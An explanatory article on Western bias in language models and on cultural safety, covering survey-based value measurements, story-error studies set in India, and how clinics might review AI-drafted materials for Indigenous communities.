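# Western Bias in Language Models and Human Review of Their Outputs in Indigenous and Cultural-Safety Contexts

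## What do Western bias and cultural safety mean?

Western bias in a language model is a systematic tendency for its outputs to favour the values, examples and viewpoints of Western, mostly English-speaking, societies. Cultural safety is a standard from New Zealand nursing under which the people receiving a service, not its provider, judge whether it is safe for their identity and culture. Both ideas are relevant because clinics, schools and universities now use language models to draft notes, lessons and leaflets for Indigenous people, and commonly rely on a member of staff to check the drafts. Whether such a check can work depends on what problems the draft contains and who is able to recognise them.

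### How a model arrives at its default answer

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Developers train it in two broad stages. In the first, called pretraining, they use an enormous body of writing, much of it in English, to adjust millions or billions of numbers inside the model so that its predictions match the text more closely. The model learns grammar and facts this way, along with habits of emphasis, such as which events usually appear in histories and what sort of family usually appears in stories. In the second stage, people compare or rate candidate answers, and developers tune the model to produce more of what the raters preferred.

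Someone who asks a question without saying where they live or what they believe therefore gets a default answer, which reflects what people wrote most often and what raters liked best. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) links the Western or Anglocentric answers found in earlier research to culturally imbalanced training text. Tuning could in principle correct the imbalance, but it can also add to it. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), tuning can narrow a model's range until it portrays whole groups one-dimensionally. Researchers disagree about how much each of these causes matters. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found Chinese-built models in the same half of a well-known map of national values as American ones, and suggests that the English-language questionnaire is a more likely cause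 than the training text.

### Four faults under one name

The phrase "Western bias" covers at least four faults, and an output can have one of them without the others.

Bias towards Western values is clearest in advice. If a user asks whether to take a job in another city while a grandparent needs care, an answer that dwells on career, independence and personal boundaries, and mentions family duty only in the last line, favours Western values. Fact-checking would not catch this bias because the answer contains no false statements.

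The dominant framing is the account of a people or event that prevails in the majority society's writing and that a model gives by default. For example, the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs, does include a cession of sovereignty by the chiefs. But nearly all of them signed a Māori text, which gives the Crown *kāwanatanga* (governorship) and keeps for the chiefs their *tino rangatiratanga* (full authority). A reader who sees only the English version learns one side of an argument that continues in New Zealand politics. Such gaps have practical effects. Irihapeti Ramsden, the Māori nurse and teacher who developed cultural safety, argued in *Cultural Safety and Nursing Education in Aotearoa and Te Waipounamu* (2002) that state schooling had left out so much colonial history that nurses could not connect it with the ill health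 they saw. She blamed those who designed the curriculum, not the nurses.

The usual meaning of stereotyping is too narrow. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines it as language that treats members of a group as alike and different from everyone else, and that makes the supposed trait a mark of genuine membership. This includes flattering and neutral stereotypes as well as hostile ones. In the New Zealand of Ramsden's childhood, the majority thought of Māori as irresponsible, and also as jolly, musical and formidable in war. Even the compliments leave little room for Māori who don't fit them, such as someone who can't sing.

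Erasure is harm by omission: a text leaves out a people, a work or a viewpoint, or denies that it exists. It is the hardest of the four to detect, because the evidence is missing by definition. For Corvi and colleagues, language erases when it makes a social order look simpler or more uniform than it is, to the cost of some group within it. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, extend the idea from groups to histories, languages and ideas, and ask anyone who alleges erasure to specify six things:

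- the target, meaning who or what has gone missing;
- the text or other output under examination;
- the knowledge that the output ought to reflect;
- the unjust social or historical pattern that the omission would repeat;
- an alternative output that repeats the pattern less;
- the way in which the actual output plays down the target, compared with that alternative.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a machine summary of a news story in which a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", where the summary could have said that police officers shot and killed him. Both versions are true, but the first omits who fired. Because critics have long documented the same evasion in press coverage of police killings, Liu and colleagues treat it as a candidate for erasure. The same reasoning applies to Indigenous history. It may be true that a language "declined" over the twentieth century, but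 if the government had a policy of suppressing it in schools, a better sentence would include that. Liu and colleagues cite work in Indigenous studies on this kind of omission, which leaves out the colonial state and makes the community appear responsible for its own loss.

The third item on the list limits what counts as erasure. A translation cannot fairly be faulted for lacking what the original lacked, but a general-purpose chatbot might be, since its users may expect it to draw on knowledge written in languages it handles badly. The fifth item matters most to anyone checking a draft, because they can notice an omission only if they already know the fuller version. Sometimes the fuller version is hard to write. Liu and colleagues discuss the question "What gives life to the body?", to which a model will tend to give a Western answer. They concede that it is difficult to say how a reply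 should do justice to several ways of knowing, but they still want practitioners to try.

In practice the faults overlap. The one-sided sentence about the Treaty, for example, uses a dominant framing and also erases the Māori text. Distinguishing the faults is still useful because they need different fixes, and fixing one can introduce another.

### Whom "Indigenous peoples" covers

Indigenous peoples identify themselves as Indigenous and have historical continuity with societies that existed on their lands before colonisation or settlement. They include Māori in New Zealand, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples in Australia, First Nations, Inuit and Métis in Canada, the Sámi of northern Europe and the Ainu of Japan. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations* (Khan, Bear and colleagues, 2026) uses "peoples" only for collective rights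 and self-determination, and "communities" or "populations" for the places where health care happens or the people a study counts. None of these terms implies uniformity. Ramsden called it naïve to assume that all Māori share one upbringing, and noted that the definition of Māori was itself under debate.

In New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United States the majority society is Western, so a text that favours the majority usually has a Western outlook and neglects Indigenous peoples. Elsewhere, a Western outlook and neglect of Indigenous peoples don't always occur together. A model trained mostly on Japanese text and tuned by Japanese raters might give un-Western advice about family duty and still describe Japan as a nation of one people. Even Japan's parliament did not recognise the Ainu as Indigenous until 2008. Conversely, a model with markedly Western values might give a sound account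 of Māori history, because New Zealand historians have written much of it in English. Balancing the training text between nations would probably reduce Western bias but could do little for the minorities within each nation.

### Cultural safety

In 1988 Ramsden ran a national *hui*, or gathering, about the experience of Māori nursing students. A first-year student listened to the talk of legal safety, ethical safety and safe clinical practice, then stood up and asked, "what about Cultural Safety?" Ramsden adopted the phrase with the student's permission. In 1992 the Nursing Council of New Zealand required cultural safety in nursing and midwifery education.

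The accepted approach at the time was transcultural nursing, which the American theorist Madeleine Leininger had based on anthropology. Nurses were to study the customs of their patients' cultures and use them to predict what each patient would need. Ramsden objected that this treated the nurse's culture as normal and the patient as exotic, when the nurse is exotic to the patient. She also objected that it led nurses to expect the same culture from everyone of the same descent, although colonisation had cut many urban Māori off from the traditions in the textbook. Some nursing schools even tested students on Māori prayers. The lawyer Moana Jackson told Ramsden, "I don't particularly want nurses to know how to sing waiata" (Māori songs); he wanted them to treat his mother properly when she was ill.

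Ramsden's teaching began with the nurse's power. In one of her classroom cases, ward staff are preparing a man for surgery and discover late that he needs an interpreter. While the interpreter is still explaining and the theatre trolley is at the bed, a female nurse arrives to shave his groin, which is unacceptable in his culture. Each step is routine for the operation, but the man is still insulted. Ramsden attributed the failure to the nurse's initial assessment, not to anything the patient did. Ramsden had chosen the word "safety" because it is subjective, "to give the power to the consumer". A nurse can work in ways that are likely to be safe, but the patient decides whether they were.

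Curtis, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Why cultural safety rather than cultural competency is required*, contrasted cultural safety with cultural competence. They reviewed 59 articles to advise the Medical Council of New Zealand, which regulates doctors. Cultural competence began in the 1980s as a broad aim, covering the behaviour, attitudes and policies that let professionals and agencies work well across cultures. Regulators and educators had tended to reduce it to knowledge about other people's customs that a clinician could finish learning. Curtis and colleagues identified power as a key difference. Under cultural safety, clinicians and their organisations examine their own culture and biases, and are accountable for providing care that is safe "as defined by the patient and their communities". They also wanted care to be measured by progress towards equal health outcomes, not by patients'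 impressions alone.

Six years later, Curtis, Loring and colleagues partly revised their position in *Refining the definitions of cultural safety, cultural competency and Indigenous health* (2025). They observe that institutions have tended to drop competence altogether, and that much of the training labelled as cultural safety still teaches competence. They hold that clinicians need both cultural competence and cultural safety. They also say that self-reflection cannot establish cultural safety, and that professionals must seek feedback from patients, colleagues and their own practice data, though the tools for measuring it remain underdeveloped. They warn against using cultural safety as another name for Indigenous health, because it also applies to differences such as age, religion and disability, and because Indigenous peoples have rights that go beyond it.

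Australia had a similar argument over how to define cultural safety. Ahpra, the national regulator of health practitioners, at first proposed to define it as the "knowledge, skills, attitudes and competencies" needed to deliver optimal care, as determined by Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Contributors to the health news site Croakey, citing Ramsden's thesis, objected that this wording made safety something providers possess. Under the definition in Ahpra's *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Health Strategy*, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander individuals, families and communities determine cultural safety, and practitioners are responsible for continuing to reflect critically on their own knowledge, conduct and power. The Lowitja Institute (2024), an Australian body for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health research, repeats the view that no practitioner or organisation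 can claim to provide cultural safety, because it is something the client experiences. In Canada, the idea has spread from health care into education, social work and justice, as shown on the *Publications* page of the National Collaborating Centre for Indigenous Health (NCCIH).

The standard has always had opponents. In the 1990s, New Zealand newspapers carried complaints that Māori interests were "socially engineering" nursing students, a parliamentary committee held hearings, and the Nursing Council's 1996 guidelines gave the Treaty a smaller place. The Council's new guidance of February 2026 makes the Treaty central again. Kaitiaki's *‘Breath of life’ for kawa whakaruruhau* (2026), a report in a nursing magazine sympathetic to the change, reports that Todd Stephenson, an ACT party member of parliament, objected to related proposals for the nurses' code of conduct on the grounds that health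 services should respond to need, not race. His objection is to duties owed to Māori in particular and does not address the claim that patients are the judges of whether care has diminished them. The more awkward problem is practical, since a provider who must wait for the recipient's judgment cannot certify anything in advance.

### Three checks on one leaflet

In an invented case, a maternity clinic asks a language model to draft a leaflet about the hours after a birth. One line reads: "Your midwife will check the placenta, and staff will then dispose of it safely."

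A midwife compares the leaflet's line about disposing of the placenta with the clinic's procedure and finds it correct. A colleague finds the tone plain and kind. Neither has checked whether the leaflet is culturally safe. Many Māori families take the placenta home and bury it in ancestral land, and the Māori word *whenua* means both placenta and land. Although the line is accurate, it follows a Western default and erases this alternative by presenting disposal as what happens.

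If the midwife notices the omission and adds "Māori families bury the placenta," the leaflet contains a stereotype, and a Māori mother who doesn't want a burial reads what her people supposedly do. A better line might be "The placenta is yours. Tell us what you would like to do with it." The midwife may be fairly confident of that wording, but only the families who use the clinic can say whether it is culturally safe. Their answer may depend less on the leaflet than on how staff behave when somebody asks for the placenta.

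The New Zealand College of Midwives' July 2026 statement, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Midwifery Practice*, treats checking accuracy and providing cultural safety as separate duties. The College says midwives must verify the accuracy of AI output before it enters clinical records. It also warns that biased tools can make some communities' realities invisible, and that AI tools "do not, in themselves, create cultural safety", which continues to depend on the midwife's relationship with the family.

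In human review, a person checks a model's output before use, as the midwife checked the draft, and can correct or reject it. Human oversight is the wider power to monitor an AI system, override it or stop its use. The clinic's manager exercises it by tracking the drafts over several months or deciding that the model should write no more leaflets. Community review is human review by people the community concerned recognises as entitled to judge. Giving the draft to the one Māori midwife on the roster is not community review unless the community recognises her in that role, and she may not want the role.

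Ramsden had in mind a nurse who could ask the patient in person. A leaflet goes to hundreds of families whom nobody will ask, so some people have to judge it on behalf of others. Community review is the nearest available substitute for each family's own judgment, though members of a community may well disagree about a line like the one on the placenta.

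## Whose values do language models express in surveys?

Since 1981, researchers on the World Values Survey, an academic project, have asked people in more than 90 countries the same questions about religion, work, family and government. The most common way to test whether a language model leans towards Western values is to ask it those questions and find the countries whose people give the most similar answers. Some studies add questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

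### How the test works

The researcher picks multiple-choice questions from the survey, such as whether employers should put citizens before immigrants when jobs are scarce, and records how the model divides its answers among the options. The researcher can either read the probability the model gives each option or ask the same question many times and count the answers. The survey's published data show the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. The researcher then calculates how similar the model's shares are to each country's, averages the results over all the questions, and ranks the countries by similarity.

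Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, scored similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. For a single question, let P be the model's shares, Q the country's, and M the average of the two. Then:

similarity = 1 − √( H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) )

H stands for entropy, which measures how evenly answers spread across the options. It is the sum of each option's share multiplied by that share's base-2 logarithm, with the minus sign dropped. With two options, H is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if opinion splits in half. When P and Q favour different options, their average is more mixed than they are, so the quantity under the root grows and the similarity falls. The similarity is 1 when P and Q are identical and 0 when they have no answers in common.

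One of the questions asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. In the data of Durmus and colleagues, 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose the economy, while the model gave that answer a probability of 1.35%. If everyone else chose democracy, the sums come out like this:

| | Chose "a strong economy" | H | H of the average with the model | Similarity to the model |
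|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.35% | 0.103 | – | – |
| United States | 41.2% | 0.978 | 0.747 | 0.55 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.656 | 0.982 | 0.22 |

The model's answers are much closer to Americans' than to Russians', but they don't match Americans' closely, since two in five Americans preferred the economy and the model almost never did. A ranking shows which country's people a model resembles most, but the model may still resemble them poorly.

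The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options. On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", it treats neighbouring answers as being as far apart as opposite ones. Many newer studies therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the answers would have to move along the scale for the two sets to match. Others use the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which condenses ten survey questions into two scores. One score runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, gender equality, environmental protection), and the other from traditional to secular values. Each country and each model is a point on the map, and the difference between them is the straight-line distance between their points.

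### The first studies

Durmus and colleagues put 2,556 survey questions, most of them from Pew, to a single chat model built by their employer, Anthropic. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Anthropic had trained the model mainly on English text and on feedback from North Americans, although a few of the written principles used in training encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

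Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked in *Which Humans?* whether the resemblance fades with cultural distance. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), they drew 1,000 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and compared them with survey data from 65 nations. They found that the model most resembled people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which psychologists call WEIRD partly to stress that most people live elsewhere. The resemblance declined steeply with distance from these societies, with a correlation of −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line fall. Joe Henrich, one of the team, measured the distance from the United States in a summary included in Marginal Revolution's *Does GPT represent a triumph of WEIRD values?* (2023).

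Tao, Viberg and colleagues published the best-known study, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, in 2023 and later extended it to models from 2024. They placed five versions of OpenAI's GPT, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the cultural map alongside 107 countries and territories. Each model answered the ten questions as "an average human being". For every model except GPT-3, they repeated the questions with other descriptions, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and averaged the results. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. GPT-4 was closest to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand.

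All five models leaned towards self-expression values. They varied on the traditional-secular axis, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional and the other two were near the world average. The models were therefore more consistently "Western" on tolerance and personal freedom than on religion or respect for authority.

### Newer models

Models tested in 2026 still lean toward self-expression values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* repeated the ten-question test with twelve models. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all fell in the self-expression half. Their average position was only 0.39 map units from the position Tao and colleagues reported for the GPT models. The lean varies in strength. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the twelve, scored 1.28 for self-expression, compared with 3.66 for GPT-4o.

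In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B. When the prompt named no country, the models' English answers differed from the human ones by 0.31 to 0.37 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results are indirect evidence of the same lean, because naming the country improved the match most for places such as Jordan, Egypt, India, China and Kenya, where people's views on social questions differ noticeably from the models' defaults.

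*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) tested whether models lean towards their home countries, using three models that anyone can download, one each from the United States, Poland and China. It asked each model to answer as 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. None of the models did best on its home country, and the Chinese one, Qwen3-4B, did worst of all on Chinese respondents. Qwen3-4B was by far the smallest of the three, so some of the error may come from weak role-play rather than culture.

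Czolgowski and Iyasele also describe a larger comparison by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, who compared seven models with people in 64 countries. The models agreed most with people in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and least with people in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. Chile's high ranking fits with the 2023 list, which had South American countries near the top, and suggests that "Western" in these studies includes more than English-speaking countries.

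### Naming a country or changing the language

Users can ask a model to answer from a particular country's perspective. Tao and colleagues tested this by asking the models to answer as an average person born and living in each of the 107 countries. With GPT-4o, the average distance from a country's real position fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and Jordan's fell from 4.10 to 0.36. With the three newest models, the prompt reduced the distance for 71% to 81% of countries. But it increased the distance for some others. With GPT-4o, Finland, which had been the closest match without the prompt, went from 0.20 to 2.43, and Taiwan went from 2.40 to 3.94. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in downloadable models, where prompting partly corrects the bias on average but fails for some countries.

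A model's answer can move in the right direction and still caricature the people it is meant to represent. Durmus and colleagues asked about sex between unmarried adults. Russians in the survey were divided, with about 31% calling it morally unacceptable and 42.1% calling it acceptable. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%. It justified this with remarks about traditional Russian families and Orthodox Christianity.

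Models can also make countries too similar to each other. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that the answers models gave for different countries bunched near the middle of almost every scale, much closer together than those countries' actual answers. A model can make both errors at once, exaggerating agreement within each country while shrinking the differences between countries.

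The form of the instruction also affects the answers. Wedgwood and colleagues compared four prompts across 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to the human ones, relative to the model's English default. A minus sign means the answers moved further away.

| Model | Question in the local language, no country named | "The user is from this country" | "Answer as a person from this country" | "Predict how a person from this country would answer" |
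|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Even the best result for GPT-5.4 closed only about a fifth of the gap. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. A clinic that tells a model its readers live in New Zealand is using something like the second prompt, which helped less than the other two country prompts for every model.

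The first column is relevant to the common hope that a model will take on a people's values when it answers in their language. Durmus and colleagues had already found that this didn't happen in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. When asked in Turkish about public calls for violent protest, their model defended free speech, although 57% of Turkish respondents thought the government should be able to prevent such statements. However, Liu, Kaneko and Chu found a modest improvement when they used the local language, and *Measuring the Machine* lists an experiment in Arabic and English in which models matched people better in the dominant language of those people's culture. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) found that in open-ended storytelling, covered in the next section, prompts in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali produced stories less like the traditional ones than English prompts did.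 Changing the language alone is at best a weak and unreliable way to change a model's values.

### How far answers depend on the wording

All of this assumes that a model has fairly stable values that a questionnaire can measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed 180 opinion questions in ways that should not matter, such as listing the options in reverse order or asking for "2" instead of "rather important". These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

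Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people from different countries, and reported that it valued American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues got a similar hierarchy when they offered four answers with no neutral one, but when they added "no preference", GPT-4o picked it in every comparison. The hierarchy therefore depends on the format of the question. This doesn't prove that the model is impartial, because developers may have trained it to avoid such comparisons. The rankings in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* may also depend on format, because it ranks countries by the choices that models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 make between pairs.

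Naming a country also looked much less effective here than in Tao's results. When Khan and colleagues asked the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries, the models' answers differed from the human answers about six times as much as the countries' answers differed from each other. Using software to search for a better prompt cut this to about twice as much. The results may differ from Tao's partly because the cultural map combines ten answers into two scores, so errors on separate questions can cancel out, whereas Khan and colleagues compared answers question by question. Their comparison may overstate the gap if it sets a model's single choices against national averages, which tend to be close together.

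*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* puts a number on the instability. For each model and question, it adds the variation between repeated runs to the variation between rewordings of the prompt, then divides the sum by the spread of average answers across the models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between runs + variation between wordings) ÷ spread between models

A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences the test is supposed to detect, which happened in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 map units, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in Tao's study. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. Llama 3.1-8B always refused to answer that question and the one on abortion, so it produced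 no data on some of the questions that best separate cultures.

These results undermine precise claims, such as that GPT-4o is closest to Finland, more than they undermine the finding of a general lean. The ratio compares noise with the differences between models, so a high value means that the test cannot tell the models apart, which is hard to do when they all lean the same way. The friendly and combative tones also pushed the models, on average, further towards self-expression and secular values, so a neutral tone does not explain the lean. The English questionnaire, which Tao and colleagues also used, might still explain it.

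### Whom a national average leaves out

Each of these scores compares a model with a country, and Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over a country hides the disagreement within it. Models match some people badly even in the countries they match best. For example, before Czolgowski and Iyasele retrained the Polish model in their study, the groups it matched worst were all elderly Americans.

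The problem is more serious for Indigenous peoples, who are a small part of most national samples. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people make up about 4% of Australia's population, and Indigenous people make up about 5% of Canada's. The share is larger in New Zealand, where Māori are more than a sixth of the population, and larger still in Guatemala and Bolivia.

Suppose a survey of 1,000 people in some country includes 40 Indigenous respondents, and asks whether the government should be free to sell public land. Among the other 960 people, 70% say yes. If only 10% of the Indigenous respondents say yes, the national figure is 67.6%. If 90% of them do, it is 70.8%. A model that says yes 70% of the time has a similarity to the country, by the formula above, of 0.98 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Its similarity to the Indigenous respondents is 0.46 in the first case and 0.78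 in the second. The national score therefore hardly depends on whether the model agrees with the Indigenous respondents.

Scoring the 40 separately would not help much, because a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and in Australia or Canada the 40 people might belong to dozens of different nations. Some might also have answered in a second language, since the World Values Survey translates its questions into what *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) calls "the native or dominant regional languages". A country-by-country survey also divides the Sámi among four averages, because they live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. GPT-4o's position next to Finland on the cultural map therefore does not show whether it shares any Sámi values, and the same is true of GPT-4's closeness to New Zealand and Māori values.

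A bigger sample would not solve the problems with the questions themselves. The ten questions used to make the cultural map cover happiness, trust, authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities people want in children. None is about land, ancestors or the survival of a language. A question about national pride may also mean something different to someone whose people never agreed to join the nation. Wedgwood and colleagues left out questions that mention local institutions, neighbourhoods or communities because they make little sense for a model. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes some of the questions closest to community life. To find out whether a model's values match those of a particular people, researchers would need to survey that people, using questions its members considered worth asking.

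### Culture as a set of categories

Some critics doubt that even a better survey would measure culture. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, argue that the usual tests reduce culture to fixed categories, such as nationality or religion, each with a list of facts and values. Researchers rarely explain why those categories should represent culture. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, cite a review of more than 90 papers on culture in language models, none of which explicitly defined "culture".

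Orlowski and colleagues take their alternative, "thick description", from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A thick description of an eyelid movement explains whether it was an accidental twitch or a wink meant as a message. A survey answer is thin because it leaves out this kind of meaning. Two Māori colleagues might both open a meeting with a *karakia* (a prayer or ritual chant), one as an act of Christian worship and the other to settle the group and acknowledge those present. One might rate the importance of God at ten and the other at two. These ratings would not show what the *karakia* meant to either of them, or that both would notice if someone skipped it.

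Orlowski and colleagues call for "thick outputs", answers that convey this kind of meaning, and set three conditions for them. The model needs an adequate picture of one limited cultural setting, because no model could represent a whole culture. It must be able to write with layers of meaning as well as get the facts right. The answer must also respond to the context and intentions in the user's prompt. If this view is correct, cultural alignment is a property of a particular exchange, so a model that scores 90% on a cultural test may still answer the next user poorly. Orlowski and colleagues would rather judge models through user feedback and ethnographic study, in which researchers observe how people use the answers in daily life.

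The argument is close to Ramsden's complaint about nurses who learned lists of customs, and like cultural safety, it leaves the final judgment to the person who receives the answer. It is weaker in practice, because the paper reports no experiment and offers no way to decide when an output is thick enough. Ethnography also takes months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. A questionnaire takes an afternoon and can at least detect a strong default lean, provided nobody treats the results as a description of any community.

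Tao and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that a model's survey answers predict its behaviour in everyday use. Studying real conversations is one way to get closer to what users receive. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analyses 300,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for things like advice on a job or a quarrel with a friend. This avoids the artificial questionnaire, but the method reduces thousands of values to four axes, such as emotional warmth against rigour. That axis could show that Claude is warmer in one language than in another, but not whether a Māori user would find the warmth appropriate.

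## What cultural assumptions appear when models write freely?

People usually ask a chatbot for a story, an email or some advice, rather than to rate the importance of God from one to ten. Its cultural assumptions show in details such as what the characters eat or who has a say in a marriage. This kind of text is harder to score than a questionnaire, because no published data show how a description of a wedding in Kolkata should read. Some researchers therefore measure which words a model is more likely to use, and others pay people from the place described to read what it wrote.

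### Filling in a blank

The simplest tests reduce the writing to a single word or phrase. Tarek Naous and colleagues introduced one such test, CAMeL, in *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023). It contains Arabic prompts and about 20,000 names, foods, places and other items, each labelled as Arab or Western. Researchers give a model an Arabic sentence with a gap, in a context that calls for an Arab answer, and compare the probabilities the model gives to Arab and Western items. The bias score is the percentage of comparisons in which the Western item gets the higher probability, so the ideal score is near zero. For example, if the sentence is about what some friends will drink after evening prayers, the model should almost never rate beer as more likely than coffee.

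Rathore reports that the sixteen models in the study, some of them trained only on Arabic, scored between 40% and 65%. Choosing at random would give about 50%, so the context made little difference, even though it should have determined the choice. The scores don't show an overwhelming preference for Western things.

*Having Beer after Prayer?* also found that models' stories linked Arab names with poverty and traditional life. Models identified Western names in text better than Arab ones, and were more likely to associate Arab names and items with negative sentiment. Naous and colleagues later built a similar test, Camellia, for nine Asian languages, and again found that models often did not favour the local item even when the context made the culture explicit.

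A gap-filling test is quick to score and easy to repeat, but it can only detect when a model chooses the wrong item. It misses the many cultural mistakes in which a model uses a local item in the wrong place.

### Stories judged by local readers

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes of that kind in stories set in India. They first showed English stories, written by GPT-4 and set in the readers' home regions, to 24 people at an Indian academic institution. In one, a wedding guest wore a *mundavalya*, an ornament that only the bride and groom wear. In another, stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sold chicken tikka, which would offend worshippers. Other stories were filled with stock details, such as filter coffee and jasmine in the south. One reader said, "I would say the writer is not from India". The researchers sorted the complaints into seven categories: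 cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, clichés, oversimplifications, factual errors, linguistic errors and logical errors.

For the main study, they hired 108 annotators from 71 Indian regions. Each read five stories of about 1,000 words set in a place they knew well, some in English and some in their own language, and marked any errors that fit the categories. The stories came from six models and were in English or one of 13 Indic languages. Of the 540 stories, 88% contained at least one error, and the average was 5.42 per story, or about one every five sentences.

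| Model | Errors per story | Culturally specific items per story | Share of those items misrepresented | Relatability, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |

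Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors partly because it included the fewest local details, such as foods, rituals and places. Gemini 2.5 Pro included almost twice as many and misrepresented a smaller share of them. Choosing the model with the fewest errors would therefore mean choosing the one with the least local detail. Error counts are a poor measure of erasure because annotators mark only what a model writes, not what it leaves out.

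The 88% figure covers spelling mistakes and plot holes as well as cultural errors, so it is not a rate of cultural bias. Errors were 56% more frequent in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil stories than in English ones, and about four times as frequent in nine languages with less digital text, such as Odia and Sindhi. Most of the increase came from faulty language. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, because the stories in those languages contained fewer local details. Bhagat and colleagues also gave each story to only one annotator, whom they had trained to look for errors. They had no human-written stories for comparison, and readers might well find errors in those too if the writer came from another region, so the differences between models are more informative than the 88% figure.

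### Missing knowledge or a poor default?

A model might misplace a statue in a story because its training didn't cover where the statue stands, or it might do so even though it can give the right location when asked. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked passages into 1,683 standalone questions, which people familiar with the regions then checked. One story placed a statue of Paona Brajabashi, a hero of Manipur, at the Polo Ground. The annotator pointed out that it stands at the Khongjom War Memorial, and the resulting question was where the statue is.

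On average, the six models answered 76.9% of the English questions correctly and 59.8% of those in Indic languages. In English, the models could usually supply the facts they had got wrong in their stories. On English questions based on their own mistakes, GPT-4.1 answered 75.7% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.0%, and Qwen3, the lowest scorer, 71.2%.

This suggests that many of the errors come from defaults. A direct question is only about where the statue is, whereas a story about a grandfather's memories just needs a plausible place for it, such as a well-known ground in the city. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models often defaulted to English-centric answers even when writing in other languages, but gave more local answers when the prompt stated the cultural context. *Location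 Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues) presents a test designed to isolate such defaults, with 2,156 questions in 12 languages about things like laws, dates and measurements. The correct answer depends on a country that the question doesn't name, so the model's answer reveals which country it has assumed.

The *TALES* questions probably overstate the models' knowledge. About 43% of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, so guessing would have helped. Only 28% of the Indic ones were, which may account for part of the gap between the languages. Some questions also contained hints that the story prompt did not. For example, one required picking which of three Odia dishes is not usually served at a wedding feast, which reveals that one of them doesn't belong there.

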